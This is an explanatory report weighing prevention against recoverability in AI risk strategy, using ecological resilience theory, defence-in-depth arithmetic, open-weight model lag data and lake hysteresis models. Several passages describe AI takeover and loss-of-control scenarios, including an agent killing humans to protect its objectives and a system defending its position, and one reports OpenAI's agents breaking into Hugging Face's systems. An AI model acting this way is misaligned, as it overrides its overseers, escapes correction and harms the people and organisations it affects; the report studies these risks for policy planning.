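# Should AI risk strategy put society's ability to recover ahead of preventing every failure?

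## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

AI risk strategy is how governments, companies and researchers plan to limit the harm that artificial intelligence may do. One dispute is whether it should put prevention or recoverability first. Prevention lowers the chance that a failure happens. Recoverability is a society's ability to notice an AI failure, stop it and restore the functions that the society values. Some writers argue that recoverability should come first because nobody can prevent every failure. Others reply that the worst failures allow no recovery, so prevention has to come first. Much of the dispute's vocabulary comes from ecologists, who have studied since the early 1970s why some forests, lakes and fisheries return after a shock while others do not.

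The failures in question can differ greatly in severity. In one hypothetical case, a faulty AI system that assigns beds and operating rooms halts a hospital's scheduling for a day. In another, an AI system takes control of the networks and machines that a society depends on, and nobody can remove it.

In the hospital, recovery means that staff see the schedule is nonsense, switch the system off, work from paper lists, and go back to an earlier version of the software the next morning. A patient whose operation came too late may still be permanently worse off, so recovery can restore a function while some of the harm remains. In the takeover, people may notice at once what has happened, but they cannot stop it, so they never begin to restore anything. They might be alive and even well fed, but they have lost the power to change their situation, which recovery requires.

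### Failure, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Here, a failure is any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This follows the 2024 definition of an "AI incident" by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's list of harms, which beSpacific reproduces, includes injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The hospital outage therefore counts as a failure, as does a crime in which the AI worked exactly as its user wished.

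A catastrophe is a failure whose harm exceeds the affected society's capacity to cope. techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* reports that the OECD defines an "AI disaster" similarly, as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope". Both definitions depend on the society's capacity, so an outage that barely affects a city with twenty hospitals could be a disaster on an island with one. A society can therefore have fewer catastrophes without having fewer failures if it copes better, and much of the case for recoverability rests on this.

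An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape a good future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide it into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, with no influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. They do not count a civilisation-scale disaster as existential if people survive, keep or can rebuild enough of what a civilisation needs, and still have or can regain a meaningful say in its direction. By definition, then, a society cannot recover from an existential catastrophe. The open questions are which failures lead to one, and how late people can still reverse them.

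The takeover case is an example of what the field calls loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, applies the term where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a scheme on the distinction between those two cases. Societies need plans for containing the system and removing the threat where regaining control would be extremely costly, and they must keep the situation from arising where it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher files this last task under "resilience", but in the terms used here it is prevention. Writers on AI often use "resilience" this loosely.

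A wide range of failures lies between the hospital and the takeover. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes three bands proposed by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI systems for dangerous behaviour. "Deviation" covers harm below the level of national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control means severe damage that is difficult, though possible, to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead uses two axes taken from earlier work, severity and persistence. A cyberattack might kill thousands of people but be over in a week, while a slow slide into dependence might do little harm on any given day but be very hard to undo. Recoverability relates most directly to persistence, so a strategy that ranks failures by severity alone will tend to miss it.

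### Two meanings of resilience

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) contrasted engineered devices with systems such as forests and fisheries. A device performs set tasks under a narrow range of predictable conditions, and its designer cares about constant performance. Forests and fisheries continually face unexpected conditions, so the main concern is whether they persist at all. Holling concluded that the two concerns call for different measures.

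Engineering resilience is how fast a system recovers from a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. For a ball at the bottom of a valley, the first is how fast it rolls back after a push, and the second is how hard a push it can take before it crosses the ridge into the next valley. Both names come from *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996). The 1973 paper calls the speed of return "stability" and uses "resilience" only for the capacity to absorb disturbance.

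A little arithmetic shows that the two measures are independent. Suppose that a push moves the ball a distance *d* from the bottom, that the ridge stands at distance *L*, and that the ball's distance from the bottom halves every *h* days. So long as *d* is smaller than *L*, the distance left after *t* days is

*x*(*t*) = *d* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

A small *h* means high engineering resilience, a large *L* means high ecological resilience, and neither determines the other. Suppose a narrow valley has *h* = 1 and *L* = 2, and a wide valley has *h* = 10 and *L* = 10. After a push of 1, the ball in the narrow valley covers seven eighths of the way back in three days, while the ball in the wide valley takes thirty days. After a push of 3, the ball in the wide valley still returns at its slow pace, but the ball in the narrow valley never does.

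Holling's example was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. Six outbreaks since the early 1700s had destroyed much of the mature balsam fir, and between outbreaks the budworm was very rare. This system is highly unstable if stability means constancy. Yet the outbreaks let spruce and birch survive in competition with the fir, the fir grew back, and the whole community persisted. Holling (1973) described the Great Lakes fisheries, by contrast, as fairly constant from year to year but easy for people to disrupt.

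Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, distinguish the width of the valley from the ball's current distance to the ridge, which they call precariousness. They add that the landscape itself can change, so a ball can end up in another valley without moving. They also warn that resilience is "not always a good thing". A polluted lake can be very resilient in its polluted state. After a system crosses a ridge, which ecologists call a regime shift, a wider new valley makes it harder to return.

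The hospital's record of fast repairs is evidence of engineering resilience, but it doesn't measure the largest shock the hospital could take and still work. The same caution applies to an AI industry that fixes its outages within hours. In the takeover, the ball is already over the ridge, so how fast it used to roll back no longer matters. If the AI system defends its position, the new state is itself resilient in the ecological sense, which is what makes it so bad. When someone claims that a society is "resilient to AI", one therefore has to ask which kind of resilience they mean, and which state of that society has it.

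Holling linked the two measures to two approaches to design. Engineers want things to be fail-safe, meaning they don't break. Ecologists who think in evolutionary terms look for safe-fail designs, in which parts break but the whole keeps working. The dispute over AI strategy is largely about which approach suits AI.

### Coping, adapting and transforming

Because people can anticipate crises and learn from them, researchers have divided social resilience into several capacities. *What Is Social Resilience?* (Keck and Sakdapolrak, 2013) reviews 68 articles and identifies three. Coping capacity is the ability to overcome a crisis with the resources at hand. Adaptive capacity is the ability to learn from past crises and adjust to possible future ones, so that the system keeps its essential functions. Transformative capacity is the ability to build new institutions that leave people better off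 and make society sturdier in later crises.

The hospital copes by using paper lists. It adapts if its managers afterwards write a fallback procedure and drill it twice a year. The health service transforms the system if it decides that no single company's AI may schedule every hospital in the country and creates a body to enforce this. Each step takes longer and needs more political agreement than the one before.

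Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They count emergency services and stocks of medical countermeasures as coping capacity, and longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, as adaptive capacity, which in their version includes transformation. Some of their adaptive measures make an attack less likely, so those measures count as prevention in this report. Gandhi and colleagues also point to a tension between coping, which tries to preserve the system as it was, and adaptation and transformation, which may require changing it. A government that restores every service just as it was before an AI failure has recovered, but it may also have restored the same weakness.

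Not everyone accepts extending the concept of resilience from ecosystems to societies. The geographers Cannon and Müller-Mahn, whom Keck and Sakdapolrak quote, called it "inadequate and even false" when writers transfer it uncritically to social life, because it hides relations of power. Thorén (2021), in *Resilience*, calls the concept "famously messy". Keck and Sakdapolrak think the criticism is serious but no reason to drop the concept. That seems right, provided we keep the criticism in mind. Unlike a forest, a society contains people who disagree about which of its states is good, so "restore the functions it values" leaves open whose values count. For example, a company whose AI product has failed and the people it harmed may well want different things restored.

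### Three layers of defence

The capacities describe what a society can do. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask instead at what stage it acts. They picture three layers between a hazard and the end of the species. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes at all. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe under way grows into a global one. Resilience, in their narrow sense, lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, because some people survive and can rebuild. To cause extinction a risk must get through all three, so its probability is a product:

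*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. They conclude that, with a large enough budget, it is usually best to put substantial money into every layer.

"Response" has nearly the same meaning here: action that keeps a failure already under way from growing into a catastrophe. Recoverability is broader than any one of the layers because it includes both response and resilience, and it applies to the hospital as well as to humanity's survival.

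One of their worked examples is an AI agent that emerges from unforeseen rapid learning and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. Prevention is weak because nobody foresees the agent, and there are few chances to respond because it scales up in very few steps. It can also anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them. For illustration, if *c* is 1 per cent and *g* and *e* are 10 per cent each, the chance of extinction, *p*, is 1 in 10,000. If the agent is capable enough to push *g* and *e* close to 1, *p* rises to about 1 in 100, practically equal to *c*, and avoiding extinction depends almost entirely on prevention. Those who want prevention first believe that the worst AI failures look like this. Their opponents doubt either that such cases are typical or that *g* and *e* must stay so high.

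The formula covers only extinction, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose to leave other existential catastrophes aside. An AI takeover that killed nobody and never led to extinction later would not count towards *p*, even if it were permanent.

### What "recovery first" can mean

The question in the title can express at least three claims:

(a) Recovery deserves more effort than it gets.

(b) Recovery should be the organising aim of strategy, with prevention serving it.

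(c) Recovery should replace most prevention.

Claim (a), which is about the margin, is the easiest to support. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, scientists from several countries expect frontier AI (the most capable systems) to do some harm despite safeguards, including to society as a whole. They want work on society's ability to absorb such harm and recover from it. Gruetzemacher complains that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and prevention. Someone can accept all of this and still regard prevention as the main task. The Singapore Consensus treats resilience as a final pillar of risk management, alongside the others.

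Claim (b) is about the purpose of the effort. Someone who holds it would focus prevention on the failures that would destroy the ability to recover, and would accept more of the rest. Holling held an earlier version of this idea. He wanted managers of natural resources to keep options open and to start from "the recognition of our ignorance" rather than from forecasts. Claim (b) does not imply (a). If many failures threaten the ability to recover, a planner who organises everything around recovery might spend more on prevention than governments and companies do today.

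Claim (c) needs much stronger premises, namely that nearly all AI failures are recoverable and that most prevention is futile or has downsides that outweigh the harm it prevents. The claim looks sensible in the hospital case but reckless in the takeover case, which suggests that nobody should assert it about AI failures in general.

Few people defend preventing every failure. Even the developers most committed to prevention choose what to prevent. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish concentrate on a handful of severe dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues note that they give less emphasis to harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. The serious opposing view is that irreversible failures must be prevented, whatever anyone does about the rest. It has roots in early work on AI safety, which,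 as *Signals in the Noise* recounts, mostly treated loss of control as a single threshold. In that work, a sufficiently capable system either remained under human control or posed an existential danger.

This view is closer to claim (b) than the slogans suggest. A planner who puts recovery first also has to prevent whatever would end recovery, and a planner who puts preventing irreversible failures first can accept a recoverable one, such as the failure that leaves the hospital working from paper lists. They disagree when nobody can tell beforehand whether society could recover from a failure. The first planner then wants to increase the range of failures society can recover from, while the second wants to prevent the failure from starting.

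## Why would anyone put recovery ahead of prevention?

Two Princeton computer scientists have made the best-known case for putting recovery first. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, urge policymakers to make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic AI risks and to reject nonproliferation, which is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. Their case, together with that of several writers who reach similar conclusions, runs roughly as follows:

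1. Nobody can reliably foresee the harms of an AI system before people use it.
2. Once one developer reaches a dangerous capability, many other people have it within months.
3. Control at a single chokepoint, such as a few licensed developers, fails everywhere at once when it fails.
4. Defences spread through society work wherever the harm comes from.
5. So strategy should put resilience ahead of restrictions on who may have AI.

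The argument also depends on the assumption that society would survive the failures that restrictions might have stopped. Critics reject this assumption because some failures may leave no chance to try again.

The conclusion also ranks resilience above only one kind of prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition from two legal scholars, Marchant and Stevens, whose *Resilience: A New Tool in the Risk Governance Toolbox for Emerging Technologies* (2017) defines resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm." Marchant and Stevens want resilience to protect a system's core values and functions, and they quote ecologists, so their idea is close to ecological resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor broaden it to include reducing both the severity of harm when harm occurs and the likelihood of harm when a shock occurs, such as the release of an open-weight model (one that anyone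 can download) or the theft of a company's model. In the terms used here, the first aim is response and recovery, and the second is prevention outside the AI model. If a water company fixes a security hole in its computer network before an attacker finds it, the company has prevented a failure, but Narayanan and Kapoor would count the repair as resilience. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to prevent failures.

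### Harms that nobody foresees

The argument predates the debate about AI. Days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the political scientist Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand for a guarantee against error before anyone tries a new technology. In *Trial Without Error*, he contrasted anticipation, which removes dangers before they strike, with resilience, "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur".

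Wildavsky thought that too much anticipation makes the worst accidents worse. Conceivable dangers are endless, so guarding against all of them is very expensive. Small organisations cannot afford this and drop out, which leaves a few large ones that respond late and in the same way. These have also used up on anticipation the resources they would need for recovery. Accidents may then become rarer, but an accident that nobody expected is more likely to be catastrophic.

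In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but held that learning from error is usually the better strategy. He thought relying on resilience alone would overload society's capacity to respond, so he would still have guarded against the most likely threats and the most dangerous ones. He also thought that the more we trust later generations to choose wisely, the less we need to anticipate dangers for them. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, he preferred resilience where many, perhaps most, of the serious risks come as surprises.

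These conditions point both ways for AI. Many of its harms are surprises, which favours resilience. But an AI takeover is an obvious candidate for the most dangerous evil, so someone who fears one can cite Wildavsky in favour of preventing it. Wildavsky argued against extra caution about the worst outcomes because a risk assessment already weighs each outcome's probability by its awfulness, so further caution counts the same fear twice. Narayanan and Kapoor can't use this argument because they think nobody can estimate the probabilities. There is no record of similar past events and no precise model of AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that policymakers should prefer robust measures, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

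Marchant and Stevens divided the cases much as Wildavsky did. They described four tools for governing new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution act before harm occurs, while liability and resilience act afterwards. They assigned AI to resilience because in 2017 the danger from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seemed "diffuse and distant". They assigned research that makes flu viruses more contagious to precaution, because an escaped virus could do irreversible and catastrophic harm. By their reasoning, AI would need more precaution if an irreversible failure began to seem close.

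Narayanan and Kapoor still call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI works against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison works only if researchers can find out whether the AI risk is real before the danger arrives.

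There is good evidence that ordinary accidents are hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests gave the model part of the answer. Misuse is hard to foresee for a different reason. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, because the harm comes from how a criminal combines the email with other innocent-looking steps. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

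### How fast capabilities spread

The premise that AI capabilities will spread rests on falling costs. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner (2025) distinguishes two possible policy targets. One is the moving frontier, where training takes more and more computing power, so few actors can keep up. The other is a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid, and its cost falls rapidly once someone has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

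Terrorists need only a fixed level of AI capability. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough soil. She thinks that using nonproliferation to prevent AI misuse indefinitely would likewise become more invasive as it became less effective.

She does not conclude that the spread of dangerous capabilities is harmless. She calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability or by forecasting the capability sooner. Suppose that a capability first appears in a closed model in January, that anyone can download an equivalent in July, and that electricity companies need eighteen months to rebuild their defences. If the companies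 start in January, the buffer gives them six months, and they are exposed for the remaining twelve. If testers had forecast the capability six months before January and developers had held back the open equivalent for six months longer, the buffer would have lasted eighteen months, long enough for the companies to finish rebuilding.

Several studies have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general capability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes similar comparisons, including one for skill at cyberattack and defence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on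 70 narrow security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

| Comparison | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general capability | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, general capability | Raschka, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Leading open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Leading open-weight models, cyber skills | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
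| Best open-weight model, cyber skills | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends on the date and the test. Raschka's top open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka points out, but that lengthens the buffer only if they tell defenders about those models.

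Even so, the premise that AI capabilities spread quickly is well supported. It is also the most worrying part of the argument, because defenders have only the same few months that make restriction look futile. AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the window has narrowed on its tests. A rival model still needs hardware to run on, but that is becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI within a year.

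### One chokepoint or many defences

Nonproliferation can mean export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, or a ban on open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the know-how is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become harsher as the cost of building models fell. They also think nonproliferation makes society brittle. If most applications run on a few permitted models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. And if a model leaks, a society that relied on keeping it secret has few other defences.

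In May 2026 they extended the argument in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures may sometimes be right, but ask for a stronger justification. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck.

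That contrast is persuasive for fixed capabilities but less so for frontier ones. Toner points out that clusters for training frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. She thinks export controls could realistically limit how many actors build such clusters, though they could never stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

Kapoor and Narayanan use cybersecurity to illustrate the benefits of spreading defences through society. The early internet brought worms that did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society responded by improving its defences rather than restricting access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Some of the testing tools, such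 as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders knew their own systems better and gained more from them.

Defenders do not always have the advantage, despite the encouraging precedent. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A developer who publishes a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and a cheap model can now exploit that flaw before users receive the fix. For flaws like these, how fast users receive the fix matters more than the months in the table.

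Kapoor and Narayanan argue that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, even with good instructions. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps. These measures work whether or not AI supplied the instructions and, unlike restrictions on AI, don't depend on knowing which model an attacker used. Some of them are also chokepoints, though, since an attacker could get around the screening by using a supplier that skips it.

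Bernardi and colleagues call this family of measures "societal adaptation", which means reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They sort the measures by where each one interrupts the path to harm. If terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance through agreements to prosecute them. Defence makes the attempt fail, perhaps because AI has already found and patched the flaws. Remedy limits the damage once the power is off, with backup generators for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. Only remedy counts as recoverability as defined here, because avoidance and defence are prevention by people other than AI developers.

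A society adapts, on their account, by going round a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the chosen responses in place and measure how well they work.

Resilience is the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. The cycle begins with a forecast, which seems to conflict with the premise that nobody can foresee AI's harms. The two are compatible if people can foresee broad kinds of harm, such as AI that finds software flaws, but not particular accidents. But then developers and regulators can foresee those broad kinds too, which somewhat weakens the case against acting before deployment. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI capabilities and do not argue against acting before deployment. They recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages so that society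 has time to adapt.

Bernardi explains the idea more plainly in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, comparing it with road safety. From around 1970, seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving reduced deaths even as the number of vehicles kept growing. The example shows that adaptation can work on a huge scale. The process also took decades, and although people kept dying on the roads during that time, the deaths never threatened society's ability to keep learning.

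### Open models and the conflict between the two aims

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures they favour into four groups:

- **Broad societal resilience:** protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Prerequisites for good defences and policy:** research on AI risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
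- **Measures that help whatever AI becomes:** early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Measures that help if AI is normal technology:** competition between developers, including through open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people on both sides of the dispute will support them. They admit that the fourth "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI", but they still cautiously recommend it and ask governments to be readier to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

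Narayanan and Kapoor accept the risk because the dangers that worry them most come from people who use AI for their own ends, and they want to keep power from concentrating in a few companies or governments. Defenders also need strong models to find the flaws that attackers are looking for. If only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the nonproliferation mindset could help create the superintelligence it is meant to prevent, because someone who doesn't trust users may let the model make safety decisions and give it access to users' private data so that it can judge their intentions. This criticism fits some nonproliferation measures, but it does not apply to chip export controls, which give no AI system more autonomy.

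The problem with the advice to change course is that some decisions cannot be reversed. A government can merge competing regulators or stop subsidising competition, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. AISI, which values open models and uses them for some of its own safety research, says that releasing one with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Users can strip out the model's safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody monitors them. An open release can therefore fail Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness test for policy, because if they are wrong about superintelligence, the release may do harm that no later policy can undo.

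Supporters of resilience could reply that nonproliferation isn't robust either. If AI is normal technology, restrictions concentrate the market and weaken the defences, and emergency powers tend to outlive their original purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension between the two approaches "inescapable". Robustness alone therefore can't decide between them, but reversibility gives some guidance. When a model would make a dangerous capability public for the first time, a delay is much easier to reverse than a release. But if people can already download something equally capable, holding back one more model achieves little. Toner takes a similar position, supporting the present pattern, in which open models match the newest closed ones only after a lag, and opposing attempts to block open equivalents permanently.

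Open models help defenders. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually capable staff. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated, saying that a ransomware crew changes its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast.

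### Fast attackers and slow governments

The exchange about the hospital points to a weakness in the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be gradual because organisations take years to change their habits, train their staff and satisfy regulators. In the 2026 essay they acknowledge that an attacker can skip all of this, so their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. But the defenders are mostly hospitals, schools and power companies, which adopt technology slowly, so the same delays that make a sudden economic upheaval unlikely also make defence harder.

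Resilience also needs a capable government. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the state has to pass laws, provide funding, coordinate its agencies, build warning systems and send information quickly to thousands of organisations. They doubt that the United States is good at this, after decades of added procedures and opportunities for veto. Restrictions on AI companies look attractive by comparison, because the president can impose them without Congress and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. The federal government has not acted even where both camps agree, for example on legal protection for safety researchers. Bernardi and colleagues give a similar warning from public health, noting that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

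This explains why governments underinvest, but it also weakens the claim that resilience is more practical. Planners have to compare the defences a government will actually build with the restrictions it will enforce, and an incapable state may do badly at both. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments should learn to make ordinary policy well, because otherwise they will be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

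The pace of AI progress also challenges the argument. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the cost of computing and herding around popular ideas might slow the development of AI methods. They also expected automated searches for software flaws to keep favouring defenders. According to AISI, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026 since it began testing in 2023. A month later Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that they did not expect a smooth transition by default.

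The first essay said its argument would hold even if AI methods advanced arbitrarily fast, since both benefits and harms come mainly from deployment. This is a reasonable defence of its economic forecast, but it does less to support resilience, because a six-month adaptation buffer is worth much less if AI advances twice as far in that time. Toner acknowledges this. She does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, though she still prefers making the most of each buffer to a permanent clampdown. She also leaves AI takeover out of the strategy. She argues that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in human hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

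## Why can some changes be undone and others not?

The dispute over AI strategy depends largely on which failures society could undo. Ecologists have a detailed account of why people can undo some changes and not others, and they worked out much of it by studying lakes. Because lakes are numerous and work in similar ways, scientists can watch the same change happen many times. In a few lakes, they can even cause it deliberately.

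The change in question is from clear water to murky green water. Sewage, manure and fertiliser bring phosphorus into a lake, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up oxygen, and fish suffocate. People then try to reverse the damage by cutting the phosphorus. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, sorted lakes by how they respond if people cut the inflow and do nothing else:

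- **Reversible:** the lake recovers immediately, in proportion to the cut.
- **Hysteretic:** the lake recovers only after an extreme cut that lasts for some time.
- **Irreversible:** no cut in the inflow is enough.

### How a lake stays turbid

In summer a deep lake separates into a warm upper layer and a cold lower one, which gets no fresh oxygen from the air. Dead algae sink into the lower layer and use up oxygen as they decay. While some oxygen remains, iron in the mud holds phosphorus there. Once the oxygen is gone, the iron changes chemical form and the phosphorus dissolves into the water. Mixing then carries it up to the light, where it feeds more algae, which die and sink. Carpenter describes this loop in *Regime Shifts in Lakes* (2003). In a clear lake the loop works in the opposite direction. Few algae sink, so the deep water keeps its oxygen and the phosphorus stays in the mud.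 The clear and turbid states are both regimes, meaning that feedbacks hold each in place.

Shallow lakes have no such layers, but they can also get stuck in a murky state. *Shallow Lake Economics Run Deep* (Wagener, 2009) describes how water plants hold down the mud and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. When algae block the light, the plants die. Fish then eat the animals that lost their shelter, waves stir up the mud, and the water becomes murkier. Even if people reduce the phosphorus, the plants cannot easily grow back in the murky water.

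### The lake in one equation

A single equation is enough to produce all three classes:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx* + *x*²/(1 + *x*²).

Here *x* is the amount of phosphorus in the water, *a* is the inflow from the land, and *b* is the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water. All three are rescaled to have no units. The last term is the feedback, which is close to zero when *x* is small, then rises steeply and levels off at 1. Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, interpret it as phosphorus released by the sediment, while Wagener uses it to represent all of a shallow lake's feedbacks.

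The lake is at rest when gains equal losses, which means that

*a* = *bx* − *x*²/(1 + *x*²).

The right-hand side gives the inflow that would hold the lake at a given *x*. If it always rises with *x*, every inflow has exactly one resting state, and a lake whose inflow rises and then falls back passes through the same states in reverse. The slope of the right-hand side is *b* − 2*x*/(1 + *x*²)². The subtracted term is largest at *x* = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where it equals 3√3/8 (about 0.65). So when *b* is above about 0.65, the slope is always positive and the lake is reversible.

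When *b* is lower, some inflows allow three resting states: one clear, one turbid, and an unstable one between them. A lake slightly clearer than the unstable state drifts back to clear water, while a slightly more turbid lake drifts towards turbid water.

People can clear a turbid lake by cutting the inflow only if the lake has no turbid resting state at zero inflow. With *a* = 0, any resting state other than *x* = 0 must satisfy *b* = *x*/(1 + *x*²). The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.5, at *x* = 1. If *b* is between 0.5 and 0.65, there is no turbid resting state at zero inflow, so a large enough cut will clear the lake, which makes it hysteretic. If *b* is below 0.5, a turbid resting state exists even with no inflow, and the lake is irreversible.

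Suppose that *b* = 0.52 and the inflow *a* to a clear lake slowly rises. Phosphorus in the water, *x*, gradually increases to about 0.31. When *a* passes about 0.074, the clear resting state disappears and *x* climbs to about 1.44 with no further increase in the inflow. This value of *a* is a threshold, the point beyond which feedbacks carry a system into another regime. Cutting the inflow back to 0.07 barely helps. The lake stays turbid until *a* falls below about 0.020, little more than a quarter of the first threshold, and then *x* drops from about 0.96 to 0.04. Ecologists call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

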